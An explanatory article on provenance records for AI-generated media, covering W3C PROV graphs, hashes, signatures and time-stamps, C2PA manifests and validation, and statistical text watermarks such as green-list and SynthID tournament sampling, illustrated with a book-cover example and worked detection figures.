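# Provenance records for AI-generated media and their use in attributing authorship

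## What a provenance record is, and the four questions it is asked

A provenance record is a stored statement of who or what made a piece of media, with which tools and inputs, and how it was later changed. Art dealers and archivists kept such records on paper long before computers. For digital text, images, video and recordings, the record is also digital and can be stored inside the file or in a separate database. Demand for these records has grown with generative AI because people often cannot tell a model's output from human work by examining the content alone. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to the marking duties in the EU's AI Act, defines provenance information as a digital record of the content's origin, how and when an AI system generated or altered it, and any processing since.

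Provenance is one kind of metadata, which is data that describes a file but is not part of its content. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the size of an image as an example of metadata that is not provenance.

### What there is to record

Many image generators are diffusion models. The program starts with random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. A neural network then removes the noise in steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the user's prompt, to produce a picture that fits the words. If the user also supplies a reference file, such as a sketch, the program encodes it too and uses it as a starting point or a constraint. What the network does at each step depends on its weights, the many numbers set by training on existing pictures. Text generators use much the same ingredients, but they compute probabilities for the next word fragment, draw one at random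 and repeat.

A model run with the same weights, prompt, reference files, seed and settings produces the same output or something very close to it, but changing the seed produces a different picture. The prompts, reference files, seed and settings make up the generation recipe. A full record would add the model's name and version, and everything people did before and after the model ran. Some people would also record the data the model was trained on.

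An illustrator making a book cover draws a sketch and gives it to an image model with a written prompt. The model returns four pictures and she picks one. She repaints the face by hand, because she dislikes the model's version, and then adds the lettering. The finished file goes to a publisher.

### The record as a graph

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such histories. Its central document, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), describes every history using three kinds of thing. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a sketch, a prompt or a file. An activity, such as drawing or running a model, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent, and can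 be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software.

Relations join these into a graph. In PROV diagrams the arrows point from the future to the past, so the history of the cover runs backwards from the finished file:

finished cover → lettering → repainted picture → repainting → chosen output → generation → sketch, prompt, seed, model

Entities and activities alternate along the chain. The picture before the repainting and the picture after it count as two entities because each has its own fixed state. The illustrator is the agent for the lettering and the repainting, and she and the image model are both agents for the generation step. Another arrow leads from the sketch back to the drawing session, where she is the only agent. If she works for a design studio, PROV can record that she "acted on behalf of" the studio, which keeps some responsibility for the result.

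An unbroken chain of arrows does not prove influence. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The session used the paint and produced the painting, yet the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. The three pictures that the illustrator rejected are much like the unused paint, although they may matter later as evidence that she made a choice. Training images are a harder case. The model can itself be an entity with a history, so arrows can run from it to its training and to every picture in the training set. PROV does not specify when derivation holds, so it leaves open whether the cover derives from any particular one of those pictures.

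PROV also does not specify how much detail to keep. A valid record could contain the single activity "made picture" or list every brushstroke. *LLMography* (2026), a proposal for documenting conversations between people and language models, notes that general provenance models like PROV do not specify how to represent prompts, corrections, rejected alternatives or a person's approval of the result. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, finds the same gap in writing, where PROV has no categories to distinguish a spelling correction from a generated passage. For images, a record can also show where changes were made. The prototype in *Who Shaped What?* (2026) links each recorded exchange between creator and model to the region of the picture it affected, which on the cover would distinguish the repainted face from the background.

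The larger limit is that a PROV graph is somebody's account of what happened. Two people can write conflicting histories of the same file that are both valid PROV, as the documentation for prov, a software library for the standard, explicitly notes. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026), which models the production of images and video as a graph on the PROV pattern, similarly cautions that drawing up the graph does not authenticate the declared history. Engineers use cryptography for that purpose.

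### Making a record checkable

The basic tool is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. The *hash function* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives two key properties. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or find two different inputs with the same hash. A record that contains the hash of the cover therefore belongs to that exact file, and the hash no longer matches if even one pixel changes.

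A digital signature shows who vouches for the record. The signer's software hashes the record and transforms the hash with a private key, which only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a proper signature supports the conclusions that the data came from the holder of the key, that they have not changed since, and that the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. Anyone who receives the record can still read it, because signing does not encrypt it.

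A public key is a number that doesn't by itself identify its owner. A certificate links the two. NIST's *public key certificate* entry describes it as a small document that contains the key and the owner's identity, signed by a certification authority that other parties have agreed to trust. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source software for provenance records, compares a certificate to a passport.

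The remaining tool establishes a date. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a procedure in which the illustrator's software would send a hash of her sketch to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds a serial number and the time from a reliable clock, signs the whole and returns it as a token. It never sees the sketch, and the protocol forbids it to identify the requester in the token. The illustrator can later prove that the sketch existed before that time. She can also use a time-stamp to show that she signed a record while her certificate was still valid, even if its issuer has since revoked it.

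A time-stamp cannot prove that the sketch is the illustrator's, since anyone who gets hold of a picture and stamps it first can claim it. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) raise this objection to both time-stamps and watermarks in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*. A signature has a related weakness. If the illustrator signs a false statement that she painted the whole cover by hand, the signature will still pass every check. Cryptography can establish which party made a statement about a file and by what time, but whether the statement can be trusted depends on whether that party is honest and in a position to know.

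A record also needs some way to stay with the content, or to be found again after the two have come apart. There are four common carriers:

- Signed metadata sit in the file or in a companion file, and can hold a long history. Platforms and users can strip them out.
- A watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content itself, which a matching detector finds. It can survive resizing and compression but usually has room only for a short identifier.
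- A fingerprint is a short descriptor that software computes from the content and stores in an index elsewhere. There is nothing in the file to remove, but the matching is approximate.
- A log is the list that a generating service keeps of its own outputs, sometimes with the account that requested each one. It helps only those whom the service allows to search it.

Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, compare metadata, watermarks and fingerprints and conclude that none is sufficient alone. Fingerprints rely on a perceptual hash, which, unlike a cryptographic hash, gives matching values to pictures that look nearly alike, so a resized copy of the cover still leads back to its record. The best-known format for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. In C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification,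 trust depends on the signer's identity.

### Origin, authorship, ownership, accountability

People consult provenance records with four questions in mind. The first is which system or device produced the content (origin). The second is whose creative choices the work expresses (authorship). In copyright law, rights arise from authorship, so the third question is who holds those rights now, whether as author, as employer or under a contract (ownership). The fourth is who must answer for making or publishing the work (accountability).

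Answering the question of origin leaves the other three open. Suppose the picture the illustrator chose carries a valid signed statement that a certain model generated it on a certain day. That day another customer types one line into the same model and puts the first picture that appears on a book cover. His file carries the same kind of statement, which is also true. The two records agree on origin, but they don't show that the illustrator began with a drawing and painted the face by hand, while the other customer contributed only a line of text. They also don't show who owns the pictures. The illustrator may have sold her rights to the publisher, which only the contract will show. If a stranger recognises herself in the face on the first cover and complains, the record may even mislead people about who is responsible, because it names the model, although the illustrator painted that face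 and the publisher printed it.

*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) makes the same distinction for harmful images. Signed metadata help to check whether the claimed tool produced a picture, but an investigator wants to know who is responsible for using it to do harm. The gap between origin and authorship is even wider for text. Xexéo points out that a passage can be AI-edited but human-authored, or AI-generated but fully reviewed, so the statement "AI was used" is often true but gives a reader very little information.

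Part of the confusion comes from vocabulary. In PROV, an image model can be an agent with "some form of responsibility", meaning that it played a part in making something, but nobody can hold the model to account in court. Gil and Miles explain PROV's "attributed to" as shorthand for saying that an agent was responsible for the activity that produced the thing, which decides neither copyright nor liability. Lee and colleagues use "authorship" to mean having generated a picture with a diffusion model, a narrower idea than creative choice. Scholarly publishers tie authorship to accountability. Xexéo reports that they refuse to list AI systems as authors because such systems cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Copyright law can separate the two, since an illustrator may be the author of a cover that a publisher is accountable for.

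The factual record is still necessary. Mugabane (2026), in *A Digital Content Provenance Approach to Support Attribution, Copyright, Intellectual Property Claims*, argues that questions of authorship, licensing and responsibility cannot be answered meaningfully without reliable information about the people, tools, resources and processes behind a work. That seems right, but someone still has to apply a rule to those facts and, for ownership, read the contract.

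### Four views of what to record

People disagree about how much of the cover's history to keep. Some want a signed record of every step, from the sketch to the lettering, that anyone who receives the file can follow. Others want only a short mark identifying the system that generated the image, because they think the public mainly needs to know whether AI produced it and this reveals less about the person who used the system. A third group would have the illustrator keep her sketch, seed and drafts, and show them if someone disputes her claim. A fourth wants to trace the output back to the model's training data and credit the artists whose pictures shaped it.

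The dispute between them depends on three points. People can rely on records only if they survive copying and resist forgery. It is uncertain whether even a complete and accurate record can establish copyright. It is also unsettled how much the law should require a record to reveal, since a full history of the cover would include everything the illustrator typed and discarded.

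## The case for a signed record of the whole making

The illustrator's cover and the one the other customer got by typing a single line can both be truthfully described as pictures that a certain model generated on a certain day. Advocates of a signed record of the whole making say this description leaves out most of what a publisher, a reader or a court might ask about. C2PA supplies both the format for a fuller record and much of the argument for it. According to its *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), anyone who looks at a file should be able to learn how far AI was involved and at which steps, which a yes-or-no label cannot show.

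The case for a full record is clearest when people and models both work on the same file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper for developers, has examples of a photograph from which a generative tool removed a tree, a recording in which a model replaced four seconds of the vocal, and a document whose summary came from a writing assistant. An AI label on the whole file would be accurate in each case, but it would suggest that a model made the photograph or the song. Leaving the label off would hide the change. C2PA labels each step separately, so one file can show a human original followed by an AI edit, or the reverse.

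Instructions matter for a similar reason. In the white paper, C2PA calls the generation recipe "essential provenance information for understanding the origin of an AI-generated asset". The recipe would distinguish the illustrator's request, which included a sketch, from the other customer's single line. It is also easiest to record the recipe at the moment of generation, when the software has the prompt, the seed and every setting in memory. A year later, someone would have to piece them together from old messages and recollection.

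The cover passes through an image generator, a painting program and the publisher's layout software, which probably come from different companies. If each company attached its own kind of label, a reader would need a different tool to read each one. C2PA's goal is a single record that continues from creation through every later change to publication, whichever programs people use.

### How software builds a manifest

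Version 2.3 of the technical specification, which C2PA (2026) released in January, sets out how software writes and checks a manifest. The basic unit is the assertion, a single statement about the file, such as "this program created the picture at 10:14". C2PA defines about twenty standard kinds of assertion, and other organisations can add their own. C2PA (2025) explains in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* that two kinds are compulsory. An actions assertion lists what happened to the file, and a hard binding ties the manifest to that file with a hash. The one exception is a short "update" manifest, which adds information when the content has not changed and so needs no new hard binding.

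The program then computes a hash of every assertion and puts the hashes into a second structure, called the claim, along with the program's name and an identifier for the file. If someone later changes a word in one of the assertions, that assertion's hash will no longer match the one in the claim.

The claim sorts its assertions into two lists. Created assertions are statements that the signer makes and takes responsibility for. Gathered assertions come from somewhere else, such as a person filling in a form, and the specification does not attribute them to the signer. If a camera writes a location into ordinary photo metadata, the signer does not vouch for it, even though the file's hash covers those bytes, but the signer does vouch for the same location if the camera puts it in a created assertion.

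Next, the program signs the claim with a private key. It doesn't need to sign each assertion separately, because the claim contains their hashes. The program then puts the signature and the signer's certificate in the manifest. It should also get a time-stamp for the signature from a time-stamping authority, because a manifest without one stops being valid when the certificate expires.

The manifest usually sits inside the picture file, so a hash of the whole file would have to cover the manifest, which contains the hash. To avoid this circularity, software reserves a block of empty space in the file and hashes everything outside it. It writes that hash and the block's position into the hard binding, then signs the claim and fills the space with the manifest. Plain text has no natural place for a block of metadata, but a program can encode the manifest in invisible Unicode characters. Software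 can also keep the manifest in a separate file, which makes sense when the history takes up more room than the picture. C2PA also allows a soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint that helps people find a manifest that has been separated from its file.

A manifest records a file's earlier history as ingredients, each of which is a parent, a component or an input. A parent is the previous version of the same work, and a file can have only one. A component is something that becomes part of the work, such as a clip in a longer film. An input is something a process used, such as a prompt. Before a program adds an ingredient, it runs the full set of checks on it and stores the results. If the ingredient has its own manifests, the program should copy them into the new file, and it stores their hashes in the new manifest. The newest manifest, called the active manifest, therefore points to its predecessor,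 which points to the one before it.

A later signer can remove an assertion from an earlier manifest, for example to protect private information, but must declare the removal in the new claim. Nobody may remove the actions or the hard binding.

### What a validator checks

A validator is a program that reads manifests and reports whether they pass. The specification lists the stages of its work in no particular order. Some stages depend on others, though, and a sensible sequence looks like this:

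1. The validator finds the manifests, usually inside the file, and takes the last one as the active manifest.
2. It reads the claim. There must be exactly one, with all its required fields.
3. It checks the time-stamp, which fixes the moment at which the signer's certificate had to be valid. If there is no usable time-stamp, it goes by the present time.
4. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and tries to trace the certificate back to an issuer on a trust list.
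5. It looks for evidence that the issuer has revoked the certificate. Asking the issuer online is optional, since the query could reveal to an observer which file someone is examining.
6. It hashes every assertion again and compares the results with the claim. It also rejects a manifest that contains an assertion missing from the claim.
7. It works back through the ingredients and checks their manifests, including the signatures. If nobody has removed anything from an earlier manifest, it can take a short cut and only compare that manifest's hash with the stored one.
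8. It hashes the file outside the reserved block and compares the result with the hard binding.

The validator can compare the manifest only with the file in hand, because it has no copies of earlier versions to hash. It can confirm that somebody signed a statement about the picture as it was before the illustrator repainted the face, but a reader who wants to check that statement against the earlier picture needs to get the picture from the illustrator. A manifest may include a thumbnail, which helps a little.

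Checking a manifest gives it one of three grades, each of which includes the one before. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid manifest also has a correct signature from a certificate that was in date and not revoked, and nobody has altered the manifest since it was signed. A trusted manifest is valid and has a certificate that leads back to a trust list. Software should not display information from a manifest that is not at least valid. If it does, it must warn the reader not to attribute the information to the signer.

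### The trust list

Anyone can generate a pair of keys and issue themselves a certificate, so a correct signature could come from anybody. To narrow this down, the C2PA Trust List names the certification authorities that C2PA has accepted as issuers of certificates to makers of hardware and software. A signer gets the "trusted" grade through its issuer. Web browsers use similar lists to decide which websites' certificates to accept. C2PA has a separate list for time-stamping authorities. A validator can also let its user add other issuers or keep a private address book of signers they already know.

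C2PA introduced the list with version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024 and at first maintained it unofficially. It now runs the list through a conformance programme that opened in June 2025. To join, a company signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that its product follows the specification and meets security requirements, such as adequate protection of the signing key. The certificate then records the product's security level. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, that more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and that there was a queue. Companies outside the programme can still declare that their products meet the standard, but C2PA warns buyers that files from such products may not work with other tools.

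The list covers trusted vendors, not creators, though the name *Content Credentials* might suggest otherwise. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, notes that the signature comes from the vendor whose hardware or software produced the claim. A trusted manifest on the finished cover would show that a recognised painting program wrote the record. It would not name the illustrator unless she added an identity assertion, which the extension is meant to allow.

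### What the standard can record about AI

Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, current as of July 2026, added a dedicated assertion for AI to a set of more general tools. C2PA's white paper explains how to combine them. The paper is guidance, and the specification prevails where the two differ.

The history in a standard manifest has to begin with one of two actions. "Created" means that the program started something new, and "opened" means that it began with an existing file. C2PA's implementation guidance treats a video that a model generates from a text prompt as created, just like a photograph or a blank canvas. For generated content, the created action must at least state the time, the tool and a digital source type. This last item is a standard term from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a body that sets technical standards for news media. Four terms matter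 here:

- *trainedAlgorithmicMedia*: a trained model made the whole work, without directly using existing media as primary inputs.
- *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia*: a generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the work.
- *compositeSynthetic*: the work combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI.
- *humanEdits*: a person made the content or the change.

If a program opens an existing file and then applies AI to it, at least one ingredient or later action must have a source type that shows AI was used.

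The boundaries between these terms are unclear. The illustrator's picture began with her sketch, and *trainedAlgorithmicMedia* fits the result only if the sketch counts as a guide rather than a primary input. C2PA's own examples are also inconsistent. One labels an AI enhancement of an existing file as fully generated media, while another labels an AI edit to part of a photograph as composite. Two programs could therefore give the same cover different labels, even if neither was designed to mislead.

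The new assertion, c2pa.ai-disclosure, describes the model. A program does not have to include it, but if it does, it must give the model type. The model's name, a unique identifier such as a web address, the scientific subject of the content and the level of human oversight are optional, although C2PA wants developers to fill them in where they can. Model type is an odd choice for the mandatory field. Some of its sample values, such as "onnx" and "flax", refer to the software format or library behind a model, which means little to most readers, so the name would be more useful.

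Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto* (2026), open-source code that follows version 2.4, lists three values for human oversight: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. This scale is better than nothing, but it can't replace the record of what each person did. Both customers of the image model would get "prompt-guided" for the generation step, even though one of them supplied a drawing.

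Regions of interest can record which part of a work an action affected. In an image, the region is a rectangle, circle or polygon, measured in pixels or in percentages of the picture, and percentages remain correct if someone resizes the file. In a video, it can be an area combined with a period of time. C2PA's example is a speaker's face that a model replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds. In a document, the region can be a run of paragraphs, and in a recording it can be a single track. The same fields can mark human edits. C2PA recommends recording regions whenever the software can identify them, but some editing tools don't work with clear regions, and a manifest without them can still be valid.

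The manifest lists the prompt, any negative prompt (a list of things the picture should not contain), each reference image and the settings as separate ingredients with the relationship "inputTo". A program can embed the text of the prompt in the manifest, though C2PA cautions that prompts may contain personal data and asks developers to obtain the writer's consent. If a reference image has its own manifest, the new manifest must link to it; otherwise, the image's entry must give its source type.

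The same relationship can point to training data. A special assertion holds hashes for a collection of files, such as a folder in a training set. Someone with a copy of the folder can confirm that it is the one the signer meant. The hashes do not prove that the developer trained the model on it or show which files, if any, influenced a particular picture.

| Part of the record | Status |
|---|---|
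| Hard binding | Mandatory, exactly one in a standard manifest |
| Actions, beginning with "created" or "opened" | Mandatory in a standard manifest |
| Time, tool and source type for newly generated content | Mandatory minimum |
| Source type showing a later use of AI | Mandatory on at least one action or ingredient |
| Trusted time-stamp | Recommended |
| AI disclosure | Optional, but model type is mandatory if a program includes it |
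| Regions of interest | Recommended where the software can identify them |
| Prompt, reference images, seed and settings | Optional |
| Hashes of training collections | Optional |

The table shows how little a generator has to write. A file that states "created at this time, by this tool, using a trained model" meets the minimum for generated content once it has its hard binding and signature. C2PA's deployment guidance describes what a supporting AI application will do in almost the same terms. The application records that the file is new, identifies the content as AI-generated, logs details such as the tool and the time, and signs the result. The description does not mention prompts or seeds. It is also general, and does not document what any particular company's generator writes. Because companies can implement the standard in different ways, C2PA advises buyers to ask for a demonstration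 of how a product marks AI content and whether it does so by default. The conformance programme would not show whether a product stores prompts, because a product can follow the standard without storing any.

### The book cover as a manifest

With software that used all the options, the illustrator's cover would end up with two manifests. Suppose she drew the sketch in a program that does not write them. She uploads it to the image generator, types a prompt and receives four pictures. The generator writes a manifest for each picture, and the one she chooses contains, in simplified form:

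```
MANIFEST 1
signer: maker of the image generator

actions
  created        3 November 2026, 10:14
                 tool: Example Generator 4
                 source type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia

ai-disclosure
  model type     diffusion
  model name     Example Generator 4
  oversight      prompt_guided

ingredients (inputTo)
  sketch         source type: humanEdits
  prompt         "woman at a lit window, night, oils"
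  settings       seed 40718, guidance 7.5, 50 steps

hard binding     hash of the chosen picture
```

The guidance setting controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, and the steps are the rounds of noise removal. The entry for the sketch is the weakest because the generator received a file and could not determine who drew it, so the source type is probably based on what the illustrator entered. That kind of information belongs among the gathered assertions, which the generator's maker does not vouch for. If her drawing program had written a manifest, the generator could have linked to it, and readers would have had the drawing program's record of the sketch.

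She then opens the picture in a painting program, repaints the face and adds the lettering. When she saves the cover, the program copies the first manifest into the new file and adds its own:

```
MANIFEST 2 (active)
signer: maker of the painting program

ingredient (parentOf)
  chosen picture, with hashes of manifest 1
  and of its signature

actions
  opened         3 November 2026, 11:02
  edited         11:05, source type: humanEdits
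                 region: rectangle around the face
  edited         12:40, source type: humanEdits
                 region: strip along the top (lettering)

hard binding     hash of the finished cover
```

Suppose a rival wants to hide the repainting and deletes the first "edited" entry. The hash of the actions assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. If he corrects the hash in the claim, the signature fails, and he does not have the key to make a new one. If he rewrites the prompt in the first manifest, it no longer matches the claim there, and the first manifest no longer matches its hash in the second. If he retouches the cover, the hard binding fails. He can still take a screenshot, which has no manifests.

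The publisher can add to the record without changing the existing entries. A short update manifest with the action "published" would show that the cover had been released, and it would use the existing hard binding because the picture has not changed.

The record for the other customer's cover would be one manifest with a prompt and some settings, and perhaps a second showing that he added a title. Anyone comparing the two records would see that the illustrator supplied a drawing and spent part of the morning on the face, neither of which appears in a bare AI label. This difference is the best evidence for the fuller record. But the record has no obvious place for the three pictures she rejected, since they are not parents, components or inputs of the cover. A developer could create a custom assertion for them, but other companies' software might not be able to display it.

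### What a valid signature leaves open

A manifest can pass every check even if it contains a false statement, as can any signed document. C2PA acknowledges this in its 2025 explanation, which states that Content Credentials do not indicate whether provenance data are "true".

Suppose, for example, that the other customer wants people to think he painted his cover. He generates a face with a model that writes no manifests, opens his picture in the same painting program that the illustrator used, pastes the face in and softens the edges with a brush. The program can detect that he changed that area, but it may be unable to determine where the pasted pixels came from, and it may label the edit *humanEdits*. If it does, the software company has signed a false statement in good faith, and the manifest still passes every check, from the hashes to the trust list.

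Defenders of the full record argue that a signature at least identifies a party who has to answer for the statement. If a company's products keep writing false labels, people can trace the labels to the company, and the issuer can revoke its certificate. The trust list also makes lying harder for individuals. Someone who runs an image model at home can write any history they like and sign it with their own certificate, but the result will only be "valid", and a careful reader will notice that it is not "trusted". C2PA expects readers to consider the signer's identity along with whatever else they know before they believe an assertion.

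These answers work better for some entries than for others. The company that ran the model knows which prompt and seed it used and usually has little reason to misstate them, so a trusted signature on the first manifest is good evidence about the generation step. But the company knows almost nothing about the sketch. The painting program is reliable about when and where an edit was made, but much less reliable about what a user pasted in. A reader should judge each entry by whether the signer could have observed what it describes. The division between created and gathered assertions helps with this if developers use it carefully and the software that displays the record shows the difference.

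A detailed record is also easier to check than a short one. Anyone with access to the same model can rerun the stored prompt, sketch, seed and settings, and if the resulting picture is clearly different, something in the record is wrong. The statement "made with AI" gives them nothing to test. Rerunning the record works only if the company keeps the old version of the model available, and it can't check what happened after generation.

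Completeness is the harder problem. C2PA accepts that people may edit a file with software that does not update its record, and argues that a later signer can attach a new manifest, which readers may trust if they trust that signer. That may be enough for a news agency that vouches for a photograph as it stands, but it does not recover the missing steps. The standard also permits deliberate gaps, and a validator does not flag a manifest that lacks a prompt. A program may summarise a branch of the history instead of keeping it, and C2PA strongly encourages developers to let creators decide whether to include certain information.

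An entry in a trusted manifest can therefore be good evidence that a step took place, but a missing entry is weak evidence that it did not. This makes the record more useful to the illustrator, who wants to show what she did, than to a reader who suspects that the other customer left something out.

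## The case for a mark that names only the generating system

A screenshot of the illustrator's cover contains no manifests, so a stranger who finds it online learns nothing about her sketch or the face she repainted. Some people therefore propose recording less information and attaching it more firmly, using a watermark inside the content that identifies the AI system involved and holds nothing about the person who used it. Anyone who copies the content copies the mark too. The company that runs the model can add the mark without asking the user for anything, and it knows first-hand that its system was used.

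A watermark can also identify the user, so leaving the user out is a deliberate restriction. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a text watermark that can carry a user's ID, the time and the model's ID. Whoever holds the key to such a mark could trace a leaflet or a private letter to an account. Supporters of the minimal mark think that learning whether AI was involved doesn't justify making this possible.

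### Hiding a signal in word choice

A durable signal in text has to come from the words themselves, because text has no pixels to adjust invisibly and retyping removes any invisible characters. Word choice can carry a signal because the software draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the language model's vocabulary, weighted by probability. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and most readers would not mind which. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* uses a three-sentence weather report with seven two-way choices, which allow 128 versions.

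In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how to hide a signal in the random choice of each token. The software computes its "random" numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens, using a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. If several tokens are equally likely, it picks the one with the highest number. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers for its tokens and find that they are suspiciously high.

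Most choices are not between equally likely tokens, so the full method, which Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, calls the Gumbel Softmax Scheme, has to allow for the model's probabilities. If a token has probability *p* and keyed number *r*, between 0 and 1, the software picks the token with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

The exponent pushes an unlikely token's number towards zero, by just enough that a token with a probability of 0.9 is still chosen in nine contexts out of ten. As *MirrorMark* (2026) explains, the detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text. The probabilities aren't required for this. The values of *r* are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text but tend to be closer to 1 in marked text. For example, when two words are equally likely, the chosen word's *r* averages two-thirds instead of a half.

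OpenAI, where Aaronson then worked, had a prototype that needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson proved an upper limit on the number of tokens needed for a given level of confidence. The limit depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens.

An early alternative is easier to picture. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, used a hash of the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the strict version of their method, the model may use only green tokens. A person who writes without knowing the lists lands on green about half the time. For a text of *T* tokens, *G* of them green, the detector computes

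z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The z-score is the number of standard errors by which the count of green tokens exceeds the expected half. A detector that flags only texts with z above 4 will wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. An unbroken run of 16 green tokens is enough to reach z = 4.

The strict rule damages the writing, because "Obama" may be on the red list just after the model has written "Barack". Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore preferred a soft version, which adds a fixed bonus to the scores of green tokens before the software turns them into probabilities. The bonus tips close choices and hardly affects near-certain ones. In a test on 200-token passages from a small open model, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts at the same threshold. The misses were mainly low-entropy passages, typically memorised text that the model was repeating. The drawback is that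 even the soft version makes green words appear more often than they otherwise would.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed, hides its signal without shifting the odds on average. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a knockout tournament that decides each token:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key to get a seed.
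2. From the seed it computes a series of keyed bits for every token in the vocabulary, one for each round of the tournament. Each bit is 0 or 1.
3. It draws a set of candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times.
4. It pairs the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher first-round bit goes through, and a random draw settles ties.
5. It pairs the winners again and compares their second-round bits, and continues until one token remains. That token goes into the text.

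A three-round tournament has eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates for every token. For long tournaments, the software can use an equivalent calculation that doesn't draw them all.

To test a text of *T* tokens, the detector recomputes the bits of each token for all *m* rounds and takes the average:

Score = (sum of all the keyed bits) / (m × T)

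Unmarked text scores about 0.5 and marked text scores higher. The detector needs the text, the key and the settings, but not the prompt or the model. It can also work on an excerpt. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) applies SynthID's method to models that write DNA sequences. It points out that the bits depend on neighbouring tokens and not on position in the whole sequence, so the detector can rebuild them from any stretch that survives.

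The number of preceding tokens in the hash is a compromise. With a four-token window, changing one word makes the detector compute the wrong seed for the next four tokens as well. A shorter window limits the damage, but *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that with no window at all the software would favour the same tokens everywhere. Repeated phrases cause a milder form of this problem, so SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the window before it has already occurred in the response.

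### A worked example

Suppose the tournament has one round and two candidates, and the model always faces two equally likely words, such as "grey" and "overcast". In half of all cases both draws produce the same word. The tournament then has no effect, and the winner's bit is 1 half the time. In the other half the draws produce different words, each with its own bit. There are four equally likely combinations (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1), and in three of them a word with a 1 wins. The mean bit of the chosen words is therefore

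0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

In 200 words of unmarked text, the mean bit varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. A mean of 0.625 is therefore about 3.5 standard errors above 0.5. Over 50 words, the standard error is twice as large, and the same mean is only 1.8 standard errors above 0.5.

Now suppose the odds are 90 to 10. The two draws differ in only 18% of cases, which gives

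0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.75 = 0.545

| Odds of the two words | Length | Mean bit | Standard errors above 0.5 | Unmarked texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 200 words | 0.625 | 3.5 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 50 to 50 | 50 words | 0.625 | 1.8 | about 1 in 26 |
| 90 to 10 | 200 words | 0.545 | 1.3 | about 1 in 10 |
| Only one possible word | any | 0.5 | 0 | about 1 in 2 |

This is why short texts are hard to test, and why factual ones are hard even at greater length. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct word is "Mathematica", whatever its keyed bit. Proofreading is an extreme case, because a model that corrects a 200-word letter may write out the whole letter again, but nearly every word is copied and so close to certain. If the model has a free choice between two words in ten places, the mean bit rises to about 0.506, which is less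 than a fifth of a standard error above 0.5 and too small a difference for any detector to tell from chance.

Each additional round helps, but less than the one before. In the 50-to-50 example, the mean bit in a second round would be about 0.609, because the first round leaves less freedom to choose. Over 200 words, two rounds give a score about 4.7 standard errors above chance, compared with 3.5 for one. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this kind of decline affects all existing watermarks that stack rounds in this way and preserve the odds. Real models choose among many words with constantly changing odds, so the figures illustrate how the signal behaves but do not predict how well any actual detector would perform.

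The example also shows how each word keeps its original probability on average. If "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins three times in four. If the bits are the other way round, it wins once in four. If they are equal, it wins half the time. The average over the four combinations is one half, the original probability of "grey". Dathathri and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of probabilities as long as each match has exactly two competitors. Larger matches would strengthen the mark but change the probabilities.

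### Whether the mark harms the writing

The writer John Gruber (2026) rejects the whole idea in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. He thinks it is unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity or quality to plant hidden clues about where a text came from.

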